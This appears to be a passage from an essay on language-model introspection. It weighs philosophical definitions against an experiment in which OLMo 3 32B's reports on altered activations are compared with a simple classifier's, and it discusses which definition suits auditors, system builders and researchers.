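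A defender could also borrow the encyclopedia's effort condition. Many philosophers hold that introspection requires a special act of reflection, so constant automatic monitoring doesn't count. Gemini reflected on its sentence because someone asked it to, whereas the thermostats monitor temperature constantly. The condition would exclude both sweating and the heating system, but some philosophers reject it because they think conscious experience itself involves constant monitoring.

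Neither addition resolves the phone case, because a person who reads the matching display can reason with what they learn, act on it at once, and look only when they choose to. Kammerer and Frankish's exclusion of scientists who study their own brain scans doesn't help much, because it depends on the scans being too slow to guide behaviour. Stoljar points out that technology could make them fast enough, and that the claim may already be false in unusual cases. He imagines a scientist who, like Jonas Salk testing his polio vaccine on himself, is his own subject, and who uses behavioural evidence about his unconscious states to decide what to do next.

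The defender could accept that reading the phone is a very indirect kind of introspection, which is consistent but gives up the ordinary meaning of the word. Or the defender could require that the system represent the state as its own, which would bring the account close to Lindsey's fourth criterion. Singh and colleagues explain a similar requirement by comparing it to programming. Every program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Gemini's statement that its temperature is high is such a description, though Gemini gets it by reading, not by inspecting its memory.

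Zakharova's objection therefore succeeds against the liberal definition as worded. But it does not show that a model judging its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote is doing only what a body does when it sweats, because the model can use its conclusion in ways that the body's temperature control does not allow.

### Choosing a line for a purpose

An auditor deciding whether to rely on a model's report needs the outsider line, with the outsider defined by what the auditor can actually do. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while the researchers altered its activations over one of them, and then had to say which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, while a simple classifier using the activations at layer 24 of 64 was right 99.1% of the time.

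The classifier needs about 46,000 multiplications (nine possible answers times 5,120 activations), and an auditor using it could stop the model less than halfway through. The auditor therefore gets a better answer on this task with less computation, so the model's report fails on the outsider line. The comparison also favored the model, because Rubin and colleagues chose the setting at which it was most accurate. When they made the alteration at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model was right only 37.7% of the time.

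The trace that the classifier uses is also present in an untrained model. When the weights were still random, a classifier found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels. A correct report about such a trace is weak evidence that a model can report anything less obvious about itself.

The classifier's advantage does not extend to everything an auditor might want to know. The classifier learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none, and classifiers of this kind were sensitive to changes in the text and the numbering. Auditors can't label examples of a problem they haven't thought of, so a model's report could still be useful for such problems if the auditor can check how often such reports are right.

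The causal line, together with a measured error rate, is usually enough for someone building a system that has to correct itself. Even Lindsey calls it useful in practice when a model notices from its own strange answers that someone has jailbroken it. The model can stop giving those answers however it found out. The route line is better suited to research on mechanisms because it determines what experimenters need to hold constant. For this reason, Zou and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, before the model had written anything it could learn from.

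None of these three lines is a good basis for comparing models with people. The causal line makes them look alike too easily, the outsider line depends on who is watching, and the route line has no agreed meaning for inner speech. The source line is closer to what philosophers ask about people, although cases like the joined twins make it uncertain that people always meet it. Stoljar's own definition similarly requires a "distinctive" process, unlike the perception and inference people use on others, but it also restricts introspection to conscious states. Comparing models with people without first deciding whether models are conscious would mean keeping the first requirement and dropping the second.
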